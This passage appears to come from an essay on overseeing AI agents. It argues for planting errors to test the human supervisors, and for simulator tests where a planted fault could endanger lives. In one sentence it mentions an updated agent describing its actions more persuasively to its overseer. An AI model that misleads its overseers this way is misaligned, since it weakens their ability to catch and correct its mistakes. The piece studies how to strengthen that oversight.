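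The agent might change before the six weeks were over. A new model could make different mistakes or describe its actions more persuasively, so a single approval test before launch is a poor fit for software that changes often. Planting errors continuously would work better, with a new simulator test whenever an update changed the errors the overseer had to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail, because developers build agents to be flexible. They add that thorough testing of agents that take many steps costs too much for most organisations, and so argue that people should supervise agents while they run. But the less testers can anticipate an agent's failures, the more the organisation depends on its supervisors, and tests of those supervisors can include only failures that someone has imagined. People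 may well do worse on unfamiliar failures, so a 90% score on planted failures should not be taken as a 90% score on all failures.

Planting faults in live work also requires that the organisation can remove the false case before it does harm, as it can with coding tools, baggage screening and admissions decisions. Swinging a robot arm at a worker to see whether the supervisor stops it, or showing a Patriot crew a false missile while its launchers are ready to fire, would put lives at risk. Those systems should be tested in a simulator, with ordinary crews at their usual staffing levels and enough routine work between faults for their attention to wander.
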